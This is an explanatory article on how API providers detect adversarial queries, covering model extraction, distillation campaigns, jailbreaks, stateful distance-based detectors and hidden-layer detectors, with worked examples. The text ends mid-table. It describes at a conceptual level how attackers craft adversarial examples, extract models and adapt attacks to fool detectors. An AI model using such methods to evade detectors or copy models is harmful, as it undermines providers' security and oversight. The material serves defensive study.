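# Detecting adversarial queries to machine-learning APIs from hidden-layer activations and distances between queries

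## What an API provider sees and what it tries to detect

Companies offer machine-learning models through an application programming interface (API). The client sends an input, called a query, over the internet and receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. An adversarial query is one that a client sends in order to attack this model, which is called the target model. Adversarial query detection is the practice of identifying such queries among all those that clients send. To do this, a provider can examine the target model's activations, which are the numbers that its internal layers output for a given input. It can also measure the distances between queries, because several kinds of attack require many similar inputs. Work on both methods began with image classifiers and now extends to large language models.

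### The two sides of the API

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft typically charge by the query and keep the model's architecture and parameters secret, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). An image classifier may return only a label ("dog") or a confidence score for every class, and a language model returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the words it chose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the ability to send queries and receive outputs query access. A black-box attack relies on query access, with little or no other knowledge of the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model in full.

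The provider has the model's weights, so it can read the activations at any layer for any query. It also knows which account sent the query and can keep that account's earlier queries. Other records can help too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it traced attackers through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. No provider can observe the work an attacker does offline on the attacker's own machines.

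Most research on detection assumes some version of the threat model in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019). A client must open an account before querying, and can then send any number of inputs of any kind. Attackers may open as many accounts as they like, but each one requires something such as a valid credit card or phone number. The provider cancels an account when it detects an attack in progress. A detector can therefore be useful if it makes attackers use up many accounts, even if they eventually succeed, so Chen and colleagues count how many accounts an attacker loses before succeeding.

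### Three aims of an adversarial query

An attacker may want to build an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Chen and colleagues define *x′* as an adversarial example if it lies within a small distance of a natural input *x*, so that d(*x*, *x′*) < ε, but the classifier *f* assigns the two different labels, *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x′*). For example, an attacker might change the pixel values in a photograph of a dog by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels it "cat".

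An attacker who had the model's weights could calculate which way to shift each pixel by taking the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, but an API client has to infer the direction from the model's answers. The crude method is to change one number in the image at a time and see how the confidence score changes. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so a single estimate of the gradient would take about 3,000 queries, and an attack needs many estimates. Practical attacks use fewer queries by trying random directions. Vassilev and colleagues divide them into score-based attacks, which use the confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only the label, and report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The queries still cluster, as Chen and colleagues explain, because each step of the attack is small and the attacker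 must sample points around it to learn where the boundary between two labels runs.

An attacker can avoid this querying because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image that fools one model tends to fool another model for the same task. The attacker can train a surrogate model, construct the adversarial example on it with full access to its gradient, and send the target model only the finished image. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-query attack because the attacker doesn't query the target model while constructing the example.

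Another aim is model extraction, which means training a copy of the target model on its answers to chosen queries. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows why larger models take more queries to extract. Suppose the model takes three inputs and returns the probability *p* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*), where σ is a fixed, invertible function. The attacker can invert σ to turn each answer into a linear equation in the four unknown parameters. The query (0, 0, 0) gives *b*, the query (1, 0, 0) gives *w*₁ + *b* and hence *w*₁, and two similar queries give *w*₂ and *w*₃, for a total of one query per parameter. Zhao and colleagues give a range of one to four queries per parameter for exact recovery of such models.

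Deep networks have millions or billions of parameters, which makes equations of this kind very hard to set up and solve. Attackers instead collect as many input-answer pairs as their budget allows and train a substitute on them. They need many pairs because each one provides little information (a label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits). The language-model industry commonly calls this a distillation attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) defines the term as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract one model's capabilities and replicate them in another. Earlier that year, Anthropic reported that campaigns it attributed to the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

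The remaining aim is to draw out forbidden output. For example, a chat model may refuse to tell a client how to make a nerve agent, but comply when the client recasts the request as a scene in a novel. Such an input is usually called a jailbreak, which Vassilev and colleagues define as a prompt from the system's own user that is intended to get round restrictions on the model's outputs. One query may be enough, because the attacker wants a single answer and doesn't need to learn how the model behaves more generally. Finding a wording that works can take many attempts, but the attacker can make them on another model whose weights are public, and some of the resulting jailbreaks also work on the target model. Other jailbreaks take several turns of conversation and start with prompts that look harmless.

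An attacker can also pursue these aims in sequence. Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that an attacker can use an extracted model to produce adversarial examples. The copy then serves as the surrogate, so the provider receives only one image from an attack that would otherwise have required hundreds of closely spaced queries.

### Activations, embeddings and distances

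Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are that layer's activations. The penultimate layer is the last hidden layer, just before the layer that produces the class scores.

A toy classifier's penultimate layer might output three numbers, where a real one would output hundreds or thousands. Suppose these activations are **a** = (1, 2, 2) for one photograph. The final layer adds the first and third numbers to get the "dog" score, 1 + 2 = 3, and uses the second number, 2, as the "cat" score. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities of 0.73 for dog and 0.27 for cat. The client receives "dog", or at most the two probabilities. A different photograph with activations **c** = (2, 2, 1) gets the same scores, so the client receives the same answer, but the provider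 can see that the activations differ. Detectors that read activations rely on this extra information.

A distance measures how different two such vectors are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Between **a** and **c** the differences are −1, 0 and 1, so the distance is √2 ≈ 1.41. Cosine distance compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. To calculate it, we multiply matching entries, add the products, divide the sum by the product of the two lengths, and subtract the result from 1. For **a** and **c** the products add up to 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 and each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the cosine distance is 1 − 8/9 ≈ 0.11.

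Euclidean and cosine distance can disagree about which vector is nearer. Suppose a third photograph gives **b** = (2, 4, 4), which is twice **a**. Its Euclidean distance from **a** is 3, about twice that of **c**, so **c** is nearer by that measure. But **b** is nearer by cosine distance, because it points in the same direction as **a** and its cosine distance from **a** is therefore 0.

An embedding is a vector that represents an input, built so that similar inputs have vectors close together. A provider can use penultimate-layer activations as embeddings or train a separate network, called a similarity encoder, to produce them. Chen and colleagues prefer using a similarity encoder to comparing raw pixels, because rotating a picture slightly changes nearly every pixel value but barely changes how the picture looks. Embeddings also take less space to store than the images.

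### From representation to action

With every kind of detector, the provider takes a representation of the query, computes a score from it, compares the score with a threshold, and acts on the result.

Chen and colleagues represent each query as an embedding from a similarity encoder and score it by its mean Euclidean distance to its *k* nearest neighbours among the same account's stored queries. With *k* = 2 and neighbours at distances 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.8, the detector flags the query as suspiciously close to earlier ones because its score is below the threshold. The provider then bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker cannot tell which query was flagged.

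A probe follows the same steps. It is a small classifier that the provider trains on the target model's activations, so its representation is the activation vector. Its score might be the estimated probability that a prompt is a jailbreak, and the action might be to stop the reply. Detectors also differ in which distances they treat as suspicious. A small distance to earlier queries suggests that someone is building an attack, while a large distance from normal data can mark a single odd input. Where to set the threshold and whom to block once a score crosses it are covered at length elsewhere.

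### Measuring errors

A detector can wrongly flag benign items or miss attacks. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items it flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attack items it flags. Suppose a detector gives ten queries the following scores, where a higher score means a more suspicious query.

| Query | Score | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | attack |
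| 2 | 0.91 | attack |
| 3 | 0.84 | benign |
| 4 | 0.77 | attack |
| 5 | 0.70 | attack |
| 6 | 0.58 | benign |
| 7 | 0.45 | benign |
| 8 | 0.39 | attack |
| 9 | 0.22 | benign |
| 10 | 0.10 | benign |

A threshold of 0.65 flags queries 1 to 5, which include four of the five attacks (a TPR of 80%) and one of the five benign queries (an FPR of 20%). Raising the threshold to 0.90 lowers the FPR to zero and the TPR to 40%. Lowering it to 0.30 catches every attack but also flags three benign queries, an FPR of 60%.

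Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This area is also the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign query. The table contains 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one attack and one benign query. Queries 1 and 2 each outscore all five benign queries, queries 4 and 5 outscore four each, and query 8 outscores two. The attack therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1.0. Because the AUROC covers every threshold, including those with an FPR too high for any business to accept, it can be high even for a detector that does badly in the range where a provider would have to run it.

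Any FPR also needs a unit, since the flagged item may be a query, an account or a traffic window (a batch of queries that the detector judges as a whole). At an FPR of 0.1% per query, an honest customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of at least one false flag if errors are independent. A provider that bans on the first flag would therefore ban most such customers.

### Stateless and stateful detectors

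A stateless detector judges each query alone. In principle, it can catch any attack that leaves a trace in a single input, such as a jailbreak in one prompt or a finished adversarial example, including one that the attacker built on a surrogate model. It is poorly suited to detecting extraction, because each query can be ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete reasoning, as many paying customers' prompts do. The extraction campaign was recognizable because variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

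A detector must be stateful to notice repetition, meaning that it compares each query with stored earlier ones. It can then catch extraction, an adversarial example that the attacker is still building, and a jailbreak that unfolds over several turns. It cannot detect a zero-query attack, because a single transferred image has no suspicious earlier queries to compare it with. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own scheme and propose running it alongside a defence against transferred examples. A stateful detector also misses a one-prompt jailbreak, unless it has already stored similar wording.

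A detector is stateful if it keeps information about earlier queries, whether it uses activations, distances or both. A detector that measures how far a query's activations lie from those of normal training data is therefore stateless, even though it uses a distance. It would be stateful if it also stored each query's activations and compared new queries with them.

How much a stateful detector can catch depends on its query store, which is its record of earlier queries. If it keeps a separate store for each account, it misses an attack spread across many accounts. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A single store for all accounts would bring the attack's queries together, but it would also produce many more chance resemblances between unrelated customers' queries. It would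 still cover only one company's traffic. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US government agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that the companies behind such campaigns deliberately spread their requests over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point.

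## Detectors trained on the hidden layers of an image classifier

A provider can train a second classifier on the target model's activations to detect a finished adversarial example from a single query. Researchers developed the main designs on image classifiers between 2017 and 2020, and later applied the idea to language models using probes. The results from those years are now dated because the target models were small and most of the images measured 32 × 32 pixels or less. They also showed that a detector trained on known attacks may recognize only those attacks, which remains a problem.

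### Why a small change shows in the hidden layers

Because each neuron computes a weighted sum, many tiny changes in its inputs can add up to a large change in the sum. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation for adversarial examples, and Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) recount it in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose a neuron reads all 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, with weights of size 0.1. If an attacker shifts each number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 3.1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.06.

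Later layers can enlarge the difference further. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, point out that each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor that is usually greater than 1, and that these factors multiply. Ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5 could make a small difference about 58 times as large. This is an upper bound, but attackers look for changes that affect the output strongly.

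Detection works only if the activations are also unusual. In the toy classifier described earlier, a dog photograph with activations (1, 2, 2) scores 3 for dog (the first and third numbers added) and 2 for cat (the second number). An adversarial version might produce (1, 3.5, 2), which scores 3.5 for cat and 3 for dog. An ordinary cat photograph might produce (0.2, 3.5, 0.3). The client receives "cat" for both images, but the adversarial one still has strong dog activations, and real cat photographs would seldom produce that combination.

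*NIC* (Ma, Liu et al., 2019) distinguishes two kinds of abnormality. An attack may change which neurons are active (have nonzero output), so that a familiar set of active neurons in one layer leads to an unfamiliar set in the next. Or the usual neurons may be active but have unusual values. The paper associates unfamiliar sets with attacks that alter a few pixels heavily, and unusual values in the early layers with attacks that alter many pixels slightly.

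### A detector that branches off the classifier

Metzen and colleagues attached a detector, a small convolutional network, to a 32-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier. The classifier had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs, and classified 91.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The detector takes the activations of one chosen layer as input and outputs a probability that the image is adversarial.

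To build the detector, they trained the classifier normally and froze its weights. They then made an adversarial version of every training image, labelled the originals 0 and the adversarial versions 1, and trained the detector to tell them apart. They call this a static detector because the attacks in its training data were generated without taking the detector into account.

The adversarial images came from three families of white-box attack, which a provider can run because it has the model's weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps. DeepFool estimates where the nearest class boundary is and moves the image just across it. For FGSM and the standard form of BIM, Metzen and colleagues limited changes to 4 levels on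 the usual scale of 0 to 255, too small for people to see.

The test set contained equal numbers of original and altered images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. These figures count false positives and missed attacks together. If the two error rates were equal, an accuracy of 90% would mean a false positive rate of 10% per image, which is far too high for an API that serves mostly honest customers.

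Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, with a different classifier, VGG16. The detector's accuracy was at least 85% in every setting except a weak version of BIM, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on a stronger version of BIM detected the weak one with 78% accuracy, so the images did contain a usable signal that the first detector had not learned.

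The best place to attach the detector depended on the attack. For FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, a middle layer worked best, where the network has extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the image's full spatial resolution. For DeepFool, the deepest position tested was better. Wójcik and colleagues later found a similar pattern. They suggested that FGSM pushes an image away from normal data quickly, so it can be detected even in early layers, whereas the activations from more careful attacks stay within the normal range for several layers and diverge only near the end. A provider that doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has to read several layers or run several detectors, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) also concluded from the experiments of Metzen and colleagues.

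### An alarm network that reads every dense layer

*DLA* (Dense-Layer Analysis), by Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), uses the activations of all the target model's dense layers instead of choosing a single layer. In a dense layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before, and image classifiers usually have one or more such layers near the output. Sperl and colleagues ran benign and adversarial images through the target model and joined each image's dense-layer activations into one vector. They then trained a separate "alarm" network, with five hidden layers, to classify the vectors as benign or adversarial. They recommend using one alarm network per attack and having a human expert examine whatever an alarm flags.

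They added two attacks to FGSM, BIM and DeepFool: projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of BIM, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that still produces the wrong label. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct and is 1 for a perfect detector. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, alarm networks tested on the attack they had trained on scored between 0.975 and 0.993, with a mean FPR of 2% per image. On CIFAR-10 they scored between 0.727 and 0.855, with a mean FPR of 22%. The worst case was the Carlini-Wagner attack on a ResNet, where the alarm caught 78% of adversarial images but flagged 37% of benign ones.

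The method also worked on text and audio. Sperl and colleagues made adversarial film reviews by replacing words with similar ones until a sentiment classifier misclassified the reviews, and detected them with an F1 score of 0.960. The score was 0.820 for adversarial recordings aimed at DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system.

Two control experiments make it more likely that the alarms respond specifically to attacks. When Sperl and colleagues added benign images with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations, the F1 score fell by at most a tenth. When they trained an alarm network on images that the classifier got wrong without any attack, it failed to detect such mistakes. An adversarial image labelled "cat" therefore seems to produce different activations from an unaltered image of a dog that the model mistakes for a cat.

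### Learning only what normal activations look like

A provider doesn't have to choose attacks for the training data if it models only benign activations and flags inputs that fit the model badly. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores directly measure how far an input's activations are from benign ones. Layer-wise autoencoders and NIC require training additional models of benign activations.

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input to a short code and rebuild the input from that code. If it is trained only on benign activations, it should rebuild unusual ones badly. Suppose an autoencoder for the toy classifier turns the ordinary cat's activations (0.2, 3.5, 0.3) into (0.3, 3.4, 0.3). The sum of the squared differences, called the reconstruction error, is 0.02. The autoencoder might turn the adversarial activations (1, 3.5, 2) into something more like a cat's, such as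 (0.4, 3.4, 0.6), for an error of 2.33.

Wójcik and colleagues trained one autoencoder at the end of each main block of layers in the target model, with codes of 64 numbers. They took the reconstruction error and the norm of the code vector from each autoencoder. They combined these values into a single score using an Isolation Forest, which learns from one class of data and scores how easily a new point can be separated from it. They also tried a supervised version, in which a classifier learned from the codes of both benign and adversarial images.

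Wójcik and colleagues tested five attacks on two types of classifier and three image sets. When the detector was trained only on benign data, its AUROC for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 was 0.97 against FGSM, but only 0.78 against DeepFool and 0.74 against the Carlini-Wagner attack. They give no FPR at a fixed threshold. Running PGD for more steps made its images easier to detect, although attackers normally expect extra steps to strengthen the attack. They had no full explanation for this, but an attacker who stops as soon as the label flips may be harder to detect than one who continues.

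NIC (Neural-network Invariant Checking) models both the values in each layer and the relation between each layer and the next. It relies on the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM), a method that draws a boundary around examples of a single class. Ma and colleagues altered it to output how well a new point fits that class. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run benign training inputs through the target model, record the activations of every layer, and train a one-class SVM for each layer.
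2. For each layer, build a small side model. It copies the target model up to that layer, with its weights frozen, and adds a new output layer that learns to predict the class from the activations there.
3. Run the benign inputs through the side models. For each pair of consecutive layers, train a one-class SVM on the two sets of class probabilities.
4. When a query arrives, run it through the target model and all the side models, and record the same quantities.
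5. Calculate how well the query fits each one-class SVM, and combine the results into a joint decision.

The side models reduce each layer to one probability per class, because a layer can be very large. One of the models that Ma and colleagues used had a layer of 802,816 neurons, so a model of two such layers would need about 1.6 million inputs. With side models and ten classes, it would need 20. In Ma and colleagues' example, the side model for an early layer might predict "bat" and the next one "bird", because the two animals share features such as wings. "Dog" followed by "bird" would be much less common in benign images, so it would be evidence that the query is adversarial.

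For a network with *R* hidden layers, this procedure gives 2*R* − 1 models, *R* of single layers and *R* − 1 of pairs. Another one-class SVM then combines their scores (*Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, 2024). Single layers can be too large to model conveniently, so when the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) reimplemented NIC, it first compressed any layer of more than 5,000 numbers to 5,000.

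Ma and colleagues tested 11 attacks on 13 models, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of face photographs. Some of the attacks changed the image visibly, such as by adding black specks like dirt on a camera lens. They report detecting over 90% of adversarial images in every case. The FPR per image was below 4% in most cases, and below 15% on ImageNet. A detector that catches 90% of attacks at an FPR of 4% must have an AUROC of at least 0.86, so these results are much better than those of the benign-only autoencoders on DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. NIC models more of the network, which may explain part of the gap. But the autoencoders' test was also harder, because some of its benign images had random noise added.

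### Attacks that were not in the training data

A supervised detector learns whatever separates its benign examples from its adversarial ones, which may be a pattern specific to one attack program. Metzen and colleagues used the ten ImageNet classes to measure how well their detectors generalized across attacks. A detector trained on FGSM images had an accuracy of 89% on FGSM but 61% on one version of DeepFool. A detector trained on the other version of DeepFool, which limits the largest change to any pixel, had an accuracy between 81% and 91% on all five attacks. But detectors trained on DeepFool generalized poorly on CIFAR-10.

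A detector trained on small adversarial changes to images usually recognized larger ones from the same attack, but one trained on large changes often missed small ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports the same asymmetry for a similar detector network. The attacker chooses the size of the change, so the provider's training data should include the smallest changes that still fool the classifier.

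Sperl and colleagues concluded that their method would most likely detect future, unknown attacks, but their results support this only for attacks that resemble the training data. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, an alarm network trained on FGSM classified about 81% of images correctly when the attack was FGSM, BIM, PGD or DeepFool. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, its accuracy was 56%, not far above guessing, and alarm networks trained on BIM, PGD or DeepFool reached at most 57%. FGSM, BIM and PGD all follow the sign of the same gradient, so success among those three is weak evidence that the method would detect a new attack. Even an alarm network trained on all the attacks together reached only 68% on Carlini-Wagner images.

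The transferred images in the same experiment are closer to what an API would receive, because Sperl and colleagues built them on a different model. Stateful detectors cannot catch such a zero-query attack, so it is the kind a provider would most want a hidden-layer detector to catch. On the ResNet, alarm networks trained on a single white-box attack classified 64% to 70% of these images correctly, and the one trained on every attack classified 74% correctly.

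Training a detector on benign data alone removes the bias towards known attacks, but it also loses the information that attack examples provide. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, Wójcik and colleagues report the AUROC for each attack with three kinds of training data.

| Training data for the detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign images and the attack in the test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
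| Benign images and FGSM only | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Benign images only | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The FGSM-trained detector's score fell by 0.15 when it was tested on DeepFool, which was not in its training data, and the benign-only detector did better there. On Carlini-Wagner images, though, training on FGSM worked much better than training on no attack. With the other classifier, a DenseNet, the DeepFool result was reversed, with scores of 0.85 after training on FGSM and 0.65 after training on benign images alone. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the supervised detectors used the full codes and the benign-only detector used two numbers per layer. Still, it gives no general reason to leave known attacks out of training. A provider could reasonably run both kinds of detector, but would then get the false positives of both.

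### The authors' own adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker can treat the detector as one more network to fool. Metzen and colleagues simulated this by changing what the attack tries to maximize, from the classifier's error alone to

(1 − σ) · *J*<sub>cls</sub> + σ · *J*<sub>det</sub>

where *J*<sub>cls</sub> is the classifier's error on the true label, *J*<sub>det</sub> is the detector's error on the label "adversarial", and σ is a number between 0 and 1. With σ = 0 the attacker ignores the detector, and with σ = 1 the attacker ignores the classifier. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the static detector's accuracy fell almost to chance while the classifier got fewer than 30% of the images right.

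As a remedy, they trained a dynamic detector. For every training batch, they generated new adversarial images against the current detector, picking σ at random each time. The dynamic detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ, a clear improvement that still leaves up to three errors in ten. A white-box attack in Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) soon defeated the method.

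Sperl and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against the classifier and alarm network together. On MNIST it still succeeded 99% of the time, although the average change to the image had to be 62% larger. On CIFAR-10 the success rate was 84.1%, and the average change rose from 0.14 to 5.06 in Euclidean distance. The defence may be weaker on CIFAR-10 than it looks, because the attack ran for at most 100 iterations there, compared with 3,000 on MNIST, and might well have done better with more.

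Ma and colleagues report that an attacker with full knowledge of NIC could still succeed, but needed changes 1.4 times larger on MNIST and took 1,200 times longer to construct them. Wójcik and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker.

In all of these adaptive tests, the attacker has access to the gradients of both networks, which an API client doesn't have. Metzen and colleagues note that a provider doesn't have to show anyone the detector's output.

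### A hidden-layer detector from 2026

Like NIC, *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) models the relation between layers, but it trains on attacks as well as benign data. It turns each query's path through the network into a graph. Each node represents a neuron, or a channel (a group of neurons that detect the same feature in different parts of the image), and holds summary statistics such as the mean activation. Edges connect nodes in successive layers and carry the learned weights. A graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, then classifies the whole graph as benign or adversarial.

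The image classifier was again a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, this time with 20 layers. Unlike most of the earlier work, *NeuroTrace* gives the TPR at an FPR of 1% per image. When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, this TPR ranged from 89% to 99% across six attacks. When Ben Hmida and colleagues trained it on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box ones, or the reverse, the TPR was between 93% and 100% at the same FPR. Taken at face value, these results show that it generalizes much better than the earlier detectors.

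There are two reasons to discount these numbers. First, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 levels out of 255, whereas Metzen and colleagues allowed 4. Larger changes are generally easier to detect, and an attacker who wants to go unnoticed would not use them. Second, the tests were small. Each same-attack test had 200 benign images, so an FPR of 1% means two false alarms. The percentages in the transfer test are consistent with 30 benign and 30 adversarial images, and 30 benign images are too few to measure an FPR of 1%.

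Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, and they compared their detector with only one other, which also uses graphs. Building the graph took 16 to 21 seconds per image in their measurements, although elsewhere they estimate 15 to 25 milliseconds. They recommend the method for offline audits and investigations after an incident. At the measured speed, an API provider could not use it to decide whether to answer a query.

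## Measuring how far a query's activations lie from normal data

A provider can record the target model's activations on benign training data and score each query by how poorly its activations fit that record, instead of training a classifier to recognize attacks. In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed four such scores for image classifiers: kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality, Mahalanobis distance and Deep k-Nearest Neighbours. All four are stateless, meaning they score each query without using earlier ones. Three of the four papers used attack examples to tune their detectors. Scores of this kind also flag unusual benign queries.

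### Why an adversarial example should fit its class badly

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, and researchers call this part the data manifold. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) assumes that adversarial examples lie off this manifold. Moving along the manifold from a dog photograph to a cat photograph would change what the picture shows. An adversarial change makes the classifier label the picture "cat" while it still shows a dog, so the altered picture probably lies off the manifold.

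The same reasoning applies to activations, where the photographs of each class form their own region. In the earlier toy classifier, an ordinary photograph of a cat had activations of (0.2, 3.5, 0.3), and an adversarial photograph of a dog labelled "cat" had (1, 3.5, 2).

Comparing a query with the stored images of its predicted class works best when an adversarial example lies far from that class's region. Feinman and colleagues point out that it can also lie very close to the region, for instance in a pocket that contains no natural images, or where the regions of two classes nearly meet. Its distance from the class then does little to distinguish it from a normal query.

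### Kernel density on the penultimate layer

Feinman and colleagues estimate how densely the stored images of a class surround the query. If the target model assigns the query *x* to class *t*, the score is

*K*(*x*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(−‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>)‖² / σ²)

where φ gives the penultimate-layer activations and the sum runs over the training images *x*<sub>i</sub> of class *t*. Each stored image adds at most 1 to the score, and adds less the farther it lies from the query in Euclidean distance. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly this contribution falls. If σ is too small, even benign queries land in gaps between stored images and score close to zero. If it is too large, the estimate blurs the edges of the class.

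With σ = 1, the ordinary cat above adds exp(−0.08) ≈ 0.92 to the score of a similar photograph with activations (0.4, 3.3, 0.3), but only exp(−3.53) ≈ 0.03 to the score of the adversarial dog. For CIFAR-10, a provider would add up 5,000 such terms, one for each training image of the class, and flag the query if the total fell below a threshold.

Feinman and colleagues compared each adversarial image with the original it came from. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image's density was lower than the original's in 76% of cases when BIM stopped as soon as the label flipped, and in 99% when it kept going. An attacker who stops early is therefore harder to detect by this measure, which agrees with the result Wójcik and colleagues got for PGD with their autoencoders.

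Feinman and colleagues added a measure of the model's uncertainty to cover the cases that density misses. They ran each image through the model 50 times, switching off a random set of neurons each time, and measured how much the outputs varied. They then used logistic regression to combine density and uncertainty into one score. The two measures fail on different attacks. Only 4% of the images from the longer BIM attack had higher uncertainty than their originals, but nearly all had lower density.

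### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures how quickly the number of neighbours around a query grows with distance. If data points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it multiplies the number by 4, and in *m* dimensions by 2<sup>*m*</sup>. This growth rate therefore gives an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill near the query, called the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

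The estimate uses the distances *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*k*</sub> from the query to its *k* nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

LID(*x*) = −[ (1/*k*) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln(*r*<sub>i</sub> / *r*<sub>*k*</sub>) ]<sup>−1</sup>

Suppose a benign query has four neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The logarithms are −1.61, −0.69, −0.22 and 0, with a mean of −0.63. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the negative reciprocal of this mean, or 1.6. An adversarial query might have neighbours at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which give a mean of −0.17 and an LID of 5.8.

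The LID depends only on the ratios between the distances to the neighbours, not on their classes, so it would be the same if every neighbour were ten times as far away. Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have a high LID because an attack can alter every pixel, whereas natural images vary in fewer ways, and because the neighbours probably come from the regions of several classes. To show how LID differs from density, they compare two points that have the same kernel density and the same mean distance to their neighbours, but LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

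To save computation, they looked for neighbours in random batches of 100 benign images and used *k* = 20 or 30. They calculated one LID for every layer, giving 26 values per image for their CIFAR-10 classifier. They then trained a logistic regression on these values to separate adversarial images from normal and randomly noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, the values became useful only in the dense layers near the output.

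### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

Euclidean distance treats every direction alike. Mahalanobis distance takes into account how the data vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where benign data rarely deviate. For a query with activations *f*(*x*), its square is

*D*²(*x*) = min<sub>*c*</sub> (*f*(*x*) − μ<sub>*c*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*f*(*x*) − μ<sub>*c*</sub>)

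where μ<sub>*c*</sub> is the mean activation vector of class *c*. The matrix Σ is the covariance, which records how much each activation varies and how much each pair of activations varies together. The minimum picks the closest class, which need not be the one that the target model assigned.

A layer with two activations and a single class is enough to show the difference. Suppose the provider has stored four dog photographs with activations (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6). Their mean is (5, 5). Averaging the squares and products of their deviations from the mean gives a variance of 5 for each activation and a covariance of 4 between them, so

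Σ = [5 4; 4 5] and Σ<sup>−1</sup> = (1/9) · [5 −4; −4 5]

with a semicolon between the rows. For a point that deviates from the mean by (*u*, *v*), the squared Mahalanobis distance is then (5*u*² − 8*uv* + 5*v*²)/9. A new query has activations (7, 3).

| Activations | Deviation from the mean | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8), stored | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 2 |
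| (2, 2), stored | (−3, −3) | 4.24 | 2 |
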